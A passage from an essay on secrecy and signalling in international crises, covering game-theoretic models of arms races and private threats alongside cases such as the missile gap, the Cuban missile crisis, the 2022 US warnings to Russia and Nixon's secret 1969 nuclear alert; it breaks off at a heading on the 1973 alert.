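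This fits the theory, but at those rates the data can contain no more than about 13 attacks, so the ratio would be very different if a few governments had decided differently. Governments that already want to attack may also favour alarming estimates, in which case their plans partly shape the estimates. A programme doesn't have to be military to be attacked. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys states that bombed nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and many of the targeted programmes were officially peaceful and under IAEA inspection.

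### Arms races that nobody wants

Uncertainty about a rival's motives can cause a spiral of fear even when its weapons are visible. Schelling found no such spiral when each side knew how likely the other was to attack without good reason. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found one when they assumed that neither side knew the other's motives.

In the model, two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, which can include political and moral costs, but not the other's. The worst outcome for either state is to be the only one without the weapon. Being the only one with it brings a small gain, and a state whose cost is below that gain will build regardless of what its rival does.

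Suppose the cost of building a weapon is spread evenly across states between 0 and 100, being unarmed against an armed rival means a loss of 110, and having the weapon alone is worth 5. Only 5 per cent of states would build whatever their rival did. But a 5 per cent chance of facing an armed rival is enough to make every state with a cost up to 10.25 build too. The chance of facing an armed rival then rises to just over 10 per cent, so states with costs up to about 16 build, then 22, then 28. Within another ten steps, every state builds, although 90 per cent of the time both states would have preferred that neither did.

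If states with low costs are rare enough, fear can stop spreading before it reaches the peaceful majority. It also can't start spreading if one side is peaceful and everyone knows it.

Talk can break the chain, which is surprising because every state wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound friendly. It works because of the states in the middle, which are fairly willing to build weapons but mostly want to match their rival. In equilibrium they send a hawkish message, while the most peaceful and the most aggressive states both send a dovish one. After two hawkish messages, both sides hold back because each has learned that the other isn't one of the most aggressive states. After one of each, both build. After two dovish messages, peaceful states hold back and aggressive ones build.

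This works because a peaceful state that hears a dovish message can rule out that the sender belongs to the middle group, and fear spread from the few committed builders to everyone else through that group. Aggressive states gain from pretending to be doves, so the message may be false, but peaceful states accept that risk as long as it is small.

Baliga and Sjöström proved that talk can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if committed builders are rare enough, which may mean very rare. With the numbers above, their equations give a 61 per cent chance that at least one side builds. If only one state in a thousand is bound to build, the chance falls to 18 per cent. As a real example of the false dove, Baliga and Sjöström cite Germany, which agreed in 1935 to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, although Hitler did not intend to keep the agreement.

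Baliga and Sjöström (2011) note in *The Hobbesian Trap* that uncertainty can restrain greed when toughness on one side makes the other more likely to back off. But it does harm when toughness on one side makes the other tougher too, as happened in the race to build long-range missiles.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed to have missiles that he did not have. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, he used its lead in rocketry to make threats, most importantly over West Berlin. In November 1959 he said one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. The United States had little evidence to check this against. Its U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended when Soviet air defences shot down a plane on 1 May 1960.

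| Date of American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | 50 to 200 by mid-1961, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 in the CIA's view |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

The early figures were mainly forecasts of what Soviet factories could produce. The agencies also had their own interests. The air force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest figures in August 1960, and the army and navy gave the lowest. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

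Satellites settled the matter. In August 1960 the first successful mission of the secret Corona programme photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined, and later missions covered most of the places where missiles were likely to be. The Soviet R-7 missile was so large that it needed railway lines and a huge launch pad, so analysts could treat photographs that showed neither as evidence that there were no missiles. The September 1961 estimate was still too high, since the Soviet Union probably had only about half a dozen launch pads ready.

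On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defence, told a meeting of businessmen in Virginia that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. He didn't mention satellites, but he said the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts. Roger Hilsman, then head of intelligence at the State Department, later wrote in *To Move a Nation* (1967) that Washington also briefed its allies, deliberately including some with Soviet spies in their governments, so that Moscow would hear the same message in secret.

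Khrushchev's bluff had brought him some attention, but it also prompted a large American build-up. Kennedy sped up the Polaris submarine and Minuteman missile programmes in early 1961, while official estimates of Soviet missile numbers were still high. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But poor information can't fully explain the arsenal's size. After learning that the missile gap was false, the administration still settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles rather than reversing the build-up, partly because the air force and Congress wanted even more.

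### From the exposed bluff to Cuba

In May 1962, seven months after Gilpatric's speech, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The plan called for 40 launchers and about 50,000 troops. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but it had hundreds of shorter-range ones. Moving some of these to Cuba would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet launchers that could hit American cities.

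Hilsman thought the speech had led to this decision. He argued that Soviet leaders already knew they were behind, and were frightened because the Americans now knew it too. A bluff can partly substitute for real missiles as long as the rival believes it. Once Gilpatric had exposed the Soviet bluff, Khrushchev needed real missiles quickly, and new intercontinental ones would take years.

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he also sent the missiles to protect Cuba. The United States had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro. Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey. He wrote that the missiles in Cuba would also help even up the balance of power.

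The size of the deployment is the best evidence that protecting Cuba was not the only aim, because tens of thousands of Soviet troops would have made an invasion very dangerous even without missiles that could reach Washington. But Gilpatric's speech was not the only cause either. Khrushchev would have been just as weak if Gilpatric had said nothing, and he would still have wanted to protect an ally. The exposed bluff probably explains the hurry better than it explains the choice of Cuba. Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech did not cause his retreat there that autumn, though people sometimes suppose it did.

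Khrushchev insisted on secrecy and planned to announce the missiles in November, when they would be ready. Castro's government wanted to publish the agreement, arguing that Cuba had the right to accept the weapons. Khrushchev refused because he expected Washington to stop an open deployment before it was finished. Two of Kennedy's closest advisers, Theodore Sorensen and McGeorge Bundy, later said that an open deployment would have been harder to oppose, since the United States had publicly put its own missiles in Turkey.

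Secrecy also kept Kennedy from making his position clear in time. He warned in September 1962 that he would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba, but by then the first were already on their way. On 19 September American intelligence concluded that Moscow was unlikely to take such a risk. A U-2 photographed the sites on 14 October, and the two governments came close to war before they reached a partly secret settlement. Each had misjudged what the other was willing to do, which is the kind of mistake Fearon predicts.

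### When openness invites pressure

If Khrushchev had told the truth in 1958, there would have been no missile gap, but the Soviet Union would have looked weak at the start of a crisis over Berlin. In the worked example, B gets 20 if everyone knows it is unarmed, but can sometimes get 60 if it might be armed. Openness prevents the war by letting the stronger side take more, so a weak state has good reason to refuse openness even if the two sides together would gain from it.

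There is some evidence that revealed weakness also invites threats of force. In early September 1961, as new satellite evidence came in, the White House aide Carl Kaysen examined how the United States might destroy the Soviet long-range force in a limited first strike. The plan made sense only because that force was small. Kennedy did not carry it out, and even in the optimistic versions some Soviet weapons might survive. But the study shows that Moscow had good reason to fear the United States knowing the true size of its force.

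The bluff gave Khrushchev little protection. The United States already had far more bombers, and it refused to give up West Berlin even when it believed the high estimates. His boasts also helped speed up the American programmes that left him further behind. Saying nothing might have served him better than boasting or fully admitting his weakness, but American analysts would still have had to guess his strength, and their guesses in 1957 and 1958 were already alarming.

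The Soviet Union became more willing to let its missiles be counted once it had more of them. In May 1972, when it had about 1,600 intercontinental missile launchers built or under construction, it signed an agreement with the United States that barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to monitor it.

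## Private threats and private bargains in a crisis

A government that is ready to fight often wants its rival to know, because the rival may then give way. A bluffing government would use the same words, so the usual advice is to make the threat in public.

### Why a rival might believe a public threat

In 1994, James Fearon explained this advice in terms of audience costs. Suppose a war would leave a leader 10 units worse off than quietly dropping a demand. If the rival resists, a leader who has said nothing in public will drop the demand, but one who has threatened war on television and would lose 12 at home by retreating will fight. So a public threat can turn an empty threat into a real one. The rival also has another reason to take it seriously, because some leaders who would be bluffing keep quiet rather than risk war or the penalty at home for retreating.

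If both leaders make such speeches, neither may be able to retreat. It is also unclear how often the mechanism matters in practice. In 2012, the historian Marc Trachtenberg looked for it in a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that it had been crucial in any of them.

### Letting the other side yield quietly

In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) modelled a crisis in which the leader making a threat and the leader receiving it both answer to people at home. In the model, a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a public threat that the target fully believes.

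An invented example shows why. Suppose that resisting gains the target 10 if the threat is a bluff and loses it 10 if the threat is real. Count yielding in private as zero. If the target thinks the threat is real with probability *p*, resisting is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 10 − 20*p*,

so it yields to a private threat once *p* passes 50 per cent. If yielding in public costs it 4 in humiliation, it yields to a public threat only when 10 − 20*p* is below −4, which means that *p* has to pass 70 per cent.

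| Target's belief that the threat is real | Private threat | Public threat |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Resists | Resists |
| 50% to 70% | Yields | Resists |
| Above 70% | Yields | Yields and loses 4 |

Privacy helps most in the middle row, where a public threat would lead to a fight and a private one would not. In the bottom row, privacy still spares the target a loss that would not benefit the sender.

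A bluffer risks nothing by making a private threat. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) summarises Kurizaki as finding that such a threat doesn't raise the target's estimate of the chance that the sender will act, but doesn't reduce it to zero either. A private threat therefore works only on a target that already took the sender fairly seriously. If the target started at 60 per cent, a private threat is enough, whereas a public threat would have to raise the estimate to 70 per cent by deterring more than a third of bluffers from making it. If the target started at 30 per cent, a private threat would fail, and a public one could work only if it deterred more than four in five bluffers.

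Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada, in which Britain acted for Canada. In 1903 the two governments sent the question to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and an English judge. President Theodore Roosevelt wrote to a Supreme Court justice who was visiting England that if the tribunal failed to agree, he would ask Congress for authority to draw the border himself. He let the justice pass this on privately to the British colonial secretary. The English judge voted with the Americans, and Britain could present its retreat as a legal ruling. Roosevelt had also quietly sent troops to Alaska, so the case doesn't show what the private threat would have achieved by itself. The ruling still left the Canadians furious.

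### When words that cost nothing carry information

Trager goes further than Kurizaki and argues that a private threat can change what the target believes. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. Germany made no public statement, moved no troops, and worded its reply too vaguely to put its reputation at stake. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria, and a Russian diplomat later said the warning was why his government dropped the idea of war.

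Trager argues that a threatened state can arm, look for allies or attack first, as well as yield or resist, and a sender who is only mildly interested in the issue won't want to provoke this. Suppose that a private threat makes the target yield half the time and arm the other half, and that the sender loses 6 if the target arms. A sender who values the prize at 10 gains 2 on average by making the threat (5 − 3). One who values it at 4 loses 1 (2 − 3) and stays silent. The target can therefore learn something about how much the sender values the prize, although the sender loses nothing just by speaking. Germany had a good deal to lose in this way, since Russia might have stopped treating it as a friend.

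The size of a demand can be informative for a similar reason. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, Trager points out that a state that asks for everything risks losing a compromise it could have had. It wouldn't run that risk unless the larger concession mattered a great deal to it, so the rival can learn something about the state's resolve even from a private demand.

In the same model, a state that is determined to fight, and thinks its rival doesn't realise this, may keep quiet so that the rival won't prepare. Sometimes the rival would have given in if warned privately, so the silence causes an avoidable war. In Trager's simulations, the chance to communicate privately still makes conflict less likely overall.

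### What changed minds in the White House

These models differ on how much a government learns from private statements, and archives can help settle the question. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) used more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and Khrushchev repeatedly threatened to hand control of the roads into it to the East Germans, who might have closed them.

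They used 3,977 classified documents, mostly cables from American diplomats to Washington, for private Soviet statements, and 10,715 translations of Soviet broadcasts and press releases for public ones. Another 3,726 documents, from the White House, recorded how American leaders interpreted Soviet signals. They split the documents into passages of about 300 words and classified 1,909 of these by hand, according to whether the Soviets expressed a willingness to use force over Berlin or, in the White House documents, whether American leaders perceived one. They then trained a statistical model on these passages to classify the rest. They also found 91 hostile actions in newspaper reports, such as the building of the Berlin Wall and the detention of American convoys.

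They then measured how the weekly number of White House documents expressing concern about Soviet resolve changed after each kind of signal. The average was about 2.5 documents a week. The ranges below cover analyses with and without controls for elections, other disputes and the change of president.

| One additional signal | Change in the same week | Change in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | +4.5% to +6.3% | +11.6% to +16.5% |
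| Private threat from a senior official | +2.1% to +3.3% | +5.4% to +8.4% |
| Private threat from any source | +0.6% to +1.0% | +1.6% to +2.6% |
| Public threat from a senior official | +0.7% to +1.1% | +1.8% to +2.8% |
| Public threat from any source | −0.4% to −0.2% | −1.1% to −0.6% |

Actions influenced the White House most, followed by private statements and then public statements, whose effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is almost the reverse of what audience-cost theory would predict. But all the effects were small. Even in the long run, a private threat from a senior official added at most about a fifth of a document.

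Katagiri and Min think that public statements lose force because governments aim them at several audiences at once. In their data, public statements by senior officials varied more in how threatening they were than private ones did, which fits this explanation. They give the example of a November 1969 speech in which President Nixon asked Americans to support his policy in Vietnam. The North Vietnamese also heard it, and accused the United States of trying to undermine secret peace talks.

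The ranking is uncertain. For senior officials, the margins of error are wide enough that the gaps between actions, private words and public words could be partly due to chance. Of the 91 actions, 81 were detentions or delays of military convoys, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of testing a missile or building a wall. The method assumes that when Soviet threats and White House worry rise in the same week, the threats caused the worry. A diplomatic cable also has a built-in advantage over a radio broadcast, because officials in Washington are expected to read it and write a memo about it.

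The study also covers a single crisis, and only the American side of it. Berlin was unusual in lasting five years, which gave both governments time to build private channels. The five months of greatest danger, in 1961, produced too few weekly observations for a separate regression. Trager's book *Diplomacy* examines the confidential papers of the British Foreign Office from 1855 to July 1914 (H-Diplo/ISSF, *Roundtable XI-16*, 2019), but those papers also show only what one government thought of the others.

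*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats in International Crises* reports an experiment with 1,203 American citizens that points the other way. Both kinds of threat made people think a country was more likely to stand firm, and public threats had a slightly larger effect. But the participants read about one threat at a time, while the White House had thousands of Soviet statements to sort through. A busy government may well find public threats less convincing than private ones, even if public threats are stronger in principle.

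None of this directly tests Kurizaki's main claim, which is about how seriously a target has to take a threat before yielding. Katagiri and Min measured how seriously the White House took a threat.

### The missiles in Turkey

The Cuban missile crisis ended in a bargain that neither side could easily have made in public. By 27 October 1962 American ships were blockading Cuba, and that day a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Khrushchev had offered in a private letter to remove his missiles if the United States promised not to invade the island. He now added, in a public broadcast, that the United States must also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The 15 Jupiters there were already close to obsolete.

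Kennedy thought most people would find the trade reasonable. But if he made it openly under threat, Turkey and other allies would conclude that Washington would bargain away their defences to protect itself. Congressional elections were also ten days off. That evening Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and told him that time was running out. He also said the Jupiters would be gone in four or five months, provided Moscow never described this as part of a deal. The next day Khrushchev announced that he was withdrawing the missiles from Cuba. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

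In Kurizaki's model, secrecy protects the side that receives the threat, but in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 it protected Kennedy, who had made the threat. He kept his reputation for firmness, while Khrushchev retreated publicly and could not reveal what he had got in return. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him two years later, the humiliation over Cuba was one of their complaints.

The promise may not have been decisive. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, found that Khrushchev had told his colleagues he was ready to withdraw before he heard about Robert Kennedy's offer. The promise probably made it easier for him to hold to that decision. The deal may not have needed to be secret either. Dean Rusk, President Kennedy's secretary of state, disclosed in 1987 that the president had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose the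 same trade publicly if the private approach failed. This suggests that the president would have accepted the political damage to avoid a war, though it depends on Rusk's memory of events 25 years earlier.

Framel (2023), in *Assessing Credibility*, studied the signals the two leaders exchanged during the crisis and concluded that both struggled to make themselves believed, in public and in private. But each thought the other's private messages were closer to his real beliefs, and found some of them credible despite knowing that the other might be bluffing.

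Part of the secret lasted for more than 25 years. Only a handful of officials knew, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not among them. In December 1962, a magazine article that President Kennedy had helped with accused Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, of having "wanted a Munich" because Stevenson had suggested trading bases. In 1989, Theodore Sorensen admitted that after Robert Kennedy's death he had edited Robert's memoir of the crisis to hide the explicit promise.

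McGeorge Bundy, who was in the room when the president's advisers agreed on the offer, wrote in 1988 that their silence had misled colleagues, allies and successors into thinking that standing firm had been enough. Leslie Gelb, a former American official, made a stronger charge in a 2012 article in *Foreign Policy*, arguing that the myth of a victory without concessions made later presidents, starting with Johnson in Vietnam, afraid to compromise with enemies.

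Bundy's complaint is hard to dispute, because Johnson and others did have a false account of how the crisis ended. Gelb's claim about the consequences is much harder to establish, because American politicians feared looking like appeasers long before 1962 and Johnson had other reasons for fighting in Vietnam. The deal had been public knowledge for over 20 years when Gelb wrote, yet he thought the myth was still causing harm. If he was right, something other than secrecy was sustaining the myth by then, though secrecy may have started it.

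### Reassuring an enemy in secret

Khrushchev had no signed promise about the Jupiters. When Dobrynin brought a letter that put the deal in writing, Robert Kennedy handed it back, explaining that it could badly damage his political career if it came out. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, gives a reason to believe such promises. A leader who secretly reassures an enemy, despite strong opposition at home, gives that enemy the power to cause a scandal and runs a risk of exposure that neither side fully controls.

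Suppose exposure would do a leader 20 units of harm and has a 20 per cent chance of happening, so the expected harm is 4. A sincere leader who expects to gain 10 from lasting cooperation comes out 6 ahead by making the secret promise. A leader who only wants to lull the enemy, and would gain 3, comes out 1 behind. The enemy therefore has some reason to believe the promise. But a leader who faces no opposition at home has nothing to fear from exposure, so the same promise from that leader is no evidence of sincerity. By this logic, Robert Kennedy's fear of the letter made his word more believable, and he gave up some of that advantage by handing it back.

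One of Yarhi-Milo's two cases is Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972. Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist, and Taiwan had powerful supporters in his party. In private he told the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that he would withdraw American forces from Taiwan in his second term. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2023) objects that a president who makes such promises while telling Americans the opposite cannot expect them to bind later presidents. This limits Yarhi-Milo's mechanism, because the threat of exposure puts much less pressure on later leaders than on the one who made the promise. Nixon resigned in 1974, and the United States did not recognise the government in Beijing until 1979.

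Her other case is the 1993 talks in Norway between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which led to the first Oslo accord. Israeli law had banned contact with the organisation until that January, so both sides knew how much a leak could hurt the Israeli government. An agreement like this has to become public eventually. If secrecy lasts too long, the people whose support it needs may feel blindsided and reject it, according to Tufts University's report of a talk on secret negotiation.

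Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that a state can sometimes reassure a rival by continuing to behave cooperatively, without making any promise. Planning an attack requires many people to communicate, and outsiders may overhear them. The state can reduce this risk by telling fewer people and monitoring them more closely, but this makes its plans worse. If secrets are hard to keep in that state, the absence of hostile signs is therefore evidence that it has no hostile plans.

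The strength of that evidence depends on how likely hostile plans were to leak. Suppose a rival initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the state is hostile. If hostile plans would have leaked 60 per cent of the time, finding none lowers that chance to about 29 per cent. If they would have leaked only 10 per cent of the time, finding none lowers it only to about 47 per cent. So a state that is good at keeping secrets has more trouble reassuring others, even when it has no hostile plans.

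Yoder and Spaniel use the case of German behaviour in July 1914, before the First World War. On 5 and 6 July, Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia. The Kaiser then left on his usual summer cruise and senior generals stayed on leave, which made Berlin look calm. Because this kind of planning needed few people, there was little to overhear, so the quiet could only partly reassure other governments.

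### Warning Russia in 2022

The best-known recent private nuclear warnings are those the United States gave Russia in autumn 2022, when Russian forces in Ukraine were losing ground. On 21 September President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that this was not a bluff. According to Bob Woodward's *War* (2024), American intelligence estimated a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use a tactical nuclear weapon if Ukraine surrounded about 30,000 Russian troops near Kherson. David Sanger's *New Cold Wars* (2024) reports a similar estimate for a Ukrainian breakthrough towards Crimea.

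The US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said on television on 25 September that Russia would face "catastrophic consequences", and that Washington had privately told Moscow in more detail what these would be. On 21 October the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, phoned his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu. According to Woodward, Austin said that any nuclear use would make the United States reconsider the limits it had set on its involvement in Ukraine. Shoigu replied that he didn't like being threatened. On 14 November, in Ankara, the CIA director, William Burns, gave a similar warning to the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

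The warnings were only partly secret. Washington announced that it had sent them, and announced the Ankara meeting on the day it took place, but kept the details private. This showed allies and voters that the government was acting, without committing President Biden to a specific response or publicly daring Putin to defy him. It also meant that Putin could refrain from using a nuclear weapon without appearing to give in to a public demand. He could say that he had never intended to use one, as he more or less did on 27 October, when he said that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense.

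This fits Kurizaki's account of why private threats work, but it doesn't show that these threats worked. Most of what outsiders know comes from American officials, who have an interest in believing that their warnings mattered. Those officials also told the journalist Jim Sciutto, for his book *The Return of Great Powers* (2024), that messages from China and India may have helped to dissuade Putin. On 4 November the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use of nuclear weapons. The situation that most worried American intelligence also never arose, because Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson in good order in early November, before Ukraine could surround them. Burns said in 2024 that the risk that autumn had been genuine, but without Russian records nobody can tell whether the warnings prevented a strike or Putin was never going to order one.

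## Secret military moves as messages

A government can send a message in words, as the United States did when it warned Russia in 2022, or through its actions. If it secretly arms a guerrilla movement or quietly puts bombers on alert, its rival may notice while the public does not. During the Berlin crisis, Soviet actions seem to have worried the White House more than private Soviet words did, but newspapers reported those actions. A secret act comes with no public explanation, so the rival has to work out what it means and then decide whether to believe it.

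### How a rival reads a covert act

Carson and Yarhi-Milo's *Covert Communication* (2017) calls a message intelligible if the rival can understand its basic meaning, and credible if the rival believes it. The paper argues that covert action can be both, because the people it is aimed at usually see it. Local allies receive the weapons, and the rival's intelligence service looks for them. Governments also share rough conventions about what such activity means. Starting a secret programme shows that a state cares about a conflict, and expanding it shows that the state cares more.

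They introduce the idea with President Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia, a neutral country where North Vietnam kept bases. The bombing began in March 1969 and lasted 14 months, and the US Air Force falsified records to hide it. The North Vietnamese troops being bombed knew about it, but their government could hardly protest, because it denied having troops there. On 2 March, Kissinger's aide Alexander Haig had written an outline that listed bombing in Cambodia among possible "signals" that the United States would escalate the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*. The peace talks in Paris stayed deadlocked. Hanoi may have missed the message, since destroying enemy bases is also ordinary in war, or it may have understood and not cared.

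### Why the rival might believe it

Carson and Yarhi-Milo name three kinds of cost that can make a covert act credible. Sunk costs are the money, weapons and lives that a state cannot get back. A government with little interest in a conflict would not give these up. In Cambodia, the sunk costs included the bombs and fuel for more than 3,800 B-52 flights.

Covert action also risks counter-escalation, where the rival responds with something worse. North Vietnam could have answered the bombing with a new offensive in the South, and Nixon showed some resolve by accepting that risk.

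A leader who hides an unpopular military move from voters has more to lose at home if it comes out, as with Yarhi-Milo's secret promises. In July 1974, 12 of the 38 members of the House Judiciary Committee voted to impeach Nixon over the secret bombing of Cambodia.

Cambodia only illustrates the theory, but Carson and Yarhi-Milo used declassified records to test it on secret American and Soviet military aid in Angola and Afghanistan. They found that both rivals and local allies noticed the aid and drew conclusions about resolve from it.

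O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, found this persuasive but asked why covert action doesn't look weak, since it usually costs less than open intervention, carries less risk of escalation and is easier to abandon. A leader who hides an operation may be planning to drop it if the public finds out.

An invented example shows when her objection holds. Suppose a state is equally likely to have a weak, moderate or strong interest in a conflict. In a later confrontation, a weakly interested state would back down, a moderately interested one would stand firm half the time, and a strongly interested one would always stand firm. The rival therefore starts by estimating a 50 per cent chance that the state will stand firm. If strongly interested states send troops openly, moderately interested ones act covertly and weakly interested ones do nothing, then covert action reveals a moderate interest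 and the estimate stays at 50 per cent. But if open intervention is too dangerous for anyone, strongly interested states also act covertly, and seeing covert action raises the estimate to 75 per cent.

Carson and Yarhi-Milo similarly argue that if a state cannot intervene openly, a rival will compare its covert action with doing nothing. O'Rourke's own research suggests that states often can intervene openly. She counted 66 covert and 6 overt American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. In most of the covert cases, such as Guatemala in 1954, American leaders could have invaded but didn't think the stakes justified it.

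She also found the case studies circular at times, because covert intervention seemed mainly to communicate a willingness to intervene covertly. It is less clear how it could show that a state would go further. States also have many other reasons to act in secret, such as surprise and low cost, so a rival may not realise that anyone is sending a message.

### Soviet pilots over Korea

In Korea, both sides seem to have understood the message. Soviet pilots began fighting American aircraft in November 1950, in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. Their orders kept them away from the sea and from enemy-held territory, where the Americans might capture them. American radio monitors soon heard them speaking Russian. Paul Nitze, then the State Department's head of policy planning, later said that Washington kept quiet because the public would have demanded retaliation.

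Moscow could show that it would fight, but only within bounds, by hiding its pilots and limiting where they flew. Carson thinks both governments kept this "open secret" because they feared escalation. That view depends on what would have happened if Washington had exposed the pilots, which nobody can know, but it is plausible because General Douglas MacArthur and his supporters in Congress were already demanding a wider war against China in 1951. A drawback of the silence was that American voters were judging a limited war without knowing that their pilots were fighting the Soviet Union.

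### The secret alert of October 1969

Nixon tried a more ambitious message seven months after the bombing of Cambodia began. He had privately warned North Vietnam that he would take drastic measures unless the Paris talks made progress by 1 November. His staff planned a campaign of bombing and mining, and one planning paper included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon called off the campaign, partly because large anti-war protests were due in October and November. He instead ordered a worldwide nuclear alert, which Burr and Kimball (2015) describe in *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"*. They think he hoped to alarm Moscow enough that it would put pressure on Hanoi. The alert applied his "madman theory", the idea that enemies would give way if they thought he might do something extreme.

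The alert had to be obvious to Soviet intelligence but hidden from nearly everyone else. The order to the bomber force, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), called for non-threatening actions that would be "discernible to the Soviets". A planning paper (1969) published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, also required the military to be able to give the public a plausible explanation.

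On 13 October the Strategic Air Command stopped its training flights and put more bombers on ground alert. Over the next two weeks the navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could, moved ships into the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan, and shadowed a Soviet merchant ship bound for North Vietnam. Some units kept radio silence. Land-based missiles took no part because they were always on high alert and could not show any increase in readiness. From 27 October, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew over Alaska for about 18 hours at a time.

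According to *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002), the senior commanders carrying out these orders did not know why Nixon had given them. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, knew that the White House wanted to show the Soviet Union that it was ready for anything around 1 November. But he complained afterwards that he couldn't judge the operation's success because its objectives were "unknown".

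The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that even State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation for the alert. Besides pressure over Vietnam, they noted that Nixon may have been trying to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. The best evidence for the Vietnam explanation is the diary of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff. On 17 October he wrote that Kissinger had told him about "signal-type activity" around the world to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam.

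### What Moscow noticed

The Soviet navy noticed the American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs recommended keeping them there so that the Soviets would continue to see them. A CIA memorandum of 27 October, released by the National Security Archive as *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), reported that two Soviet missile ships had turned round in the Red Sea, probably in part because of the American ships. But Somalia's president had just been assassinated, and the CIA thought Moscow might have connected the American ships with the coup that followed. The CIA thought only one of the Soviet and Chinese military moves it had observed was clearly related to the American alert, and even that one might have had another cause.

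The United States was also running HIGH HEELS, an annual nuclear command exercise, and the Soviets knew about it. The CIA thought some Soviet activity reflected interest in the exercise. The Soviets therefore had to distinguish a real alert from a rehearsal for nuclear war that was taking place at the same time.

In the same fortnight, Lin Biao put Chinese forces on alert against a feared Soviet attack. Washington was trying to send a message with its own forces at the time, but the CIA did not know why China had gone on alert. It thought the alert might be a response to Soviet moves, American moves or both.

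Burr and Kimball found no sign in Soviet memoirs that Moscow's leaders were aware of the alert, and it did not change Soviet policy on Vietnam or Hanoi's position in Paris. The National Security Archive suggests that Moscow may have seen it as a bluff. If so, Moscow was largely right, because Nixon had already cancelled the attack that the alert was supposed to foreshadow. The alert also had little else to make it credible, because the planners had kept the moves unthreatening to limit the risk of counter-escalation, and ships and bombers can return to normal within days. If the aim was to protect China, the alert may have worked better, since the Soviets did not strike. But Moscow and Beijing had already agreed to start border talks on 20 October.

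### The danger of a message nobody explained

The alert was also risky. A Defense Intelligence Agency official warned beforehand that the Soviets might intercept a message about using nuclear weapons from the HIGH HEELS exercise while they were watching real American forces get ready. He thought this could create "a hazardous situation". The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird confined HIGH HEELS to officials in the Washington area.

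The bomber flights carried a risk of accident. The crews had to refuel in the air, and according to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, these were the first flights with nuclear weapons aboard since a B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. Military records show the bombers circling over Alaska, with six flights on each of three days, although Suri, in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*, describes 18 bombers racing towards the Soviet Union. Kissinger told Suri decades later that the operation was a warning and designed to be safe.

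It was hard for the White House to guarantee that. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003) reports that some commanders resisted or ignored parts of their orders, while others carried them out more vigorously than the president's aims required. Commanders who don't know they are sending a message can't judge which details might spoil it. The paper concludes that the operation was ineffective and dangerous.

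### The public alert of October 1973

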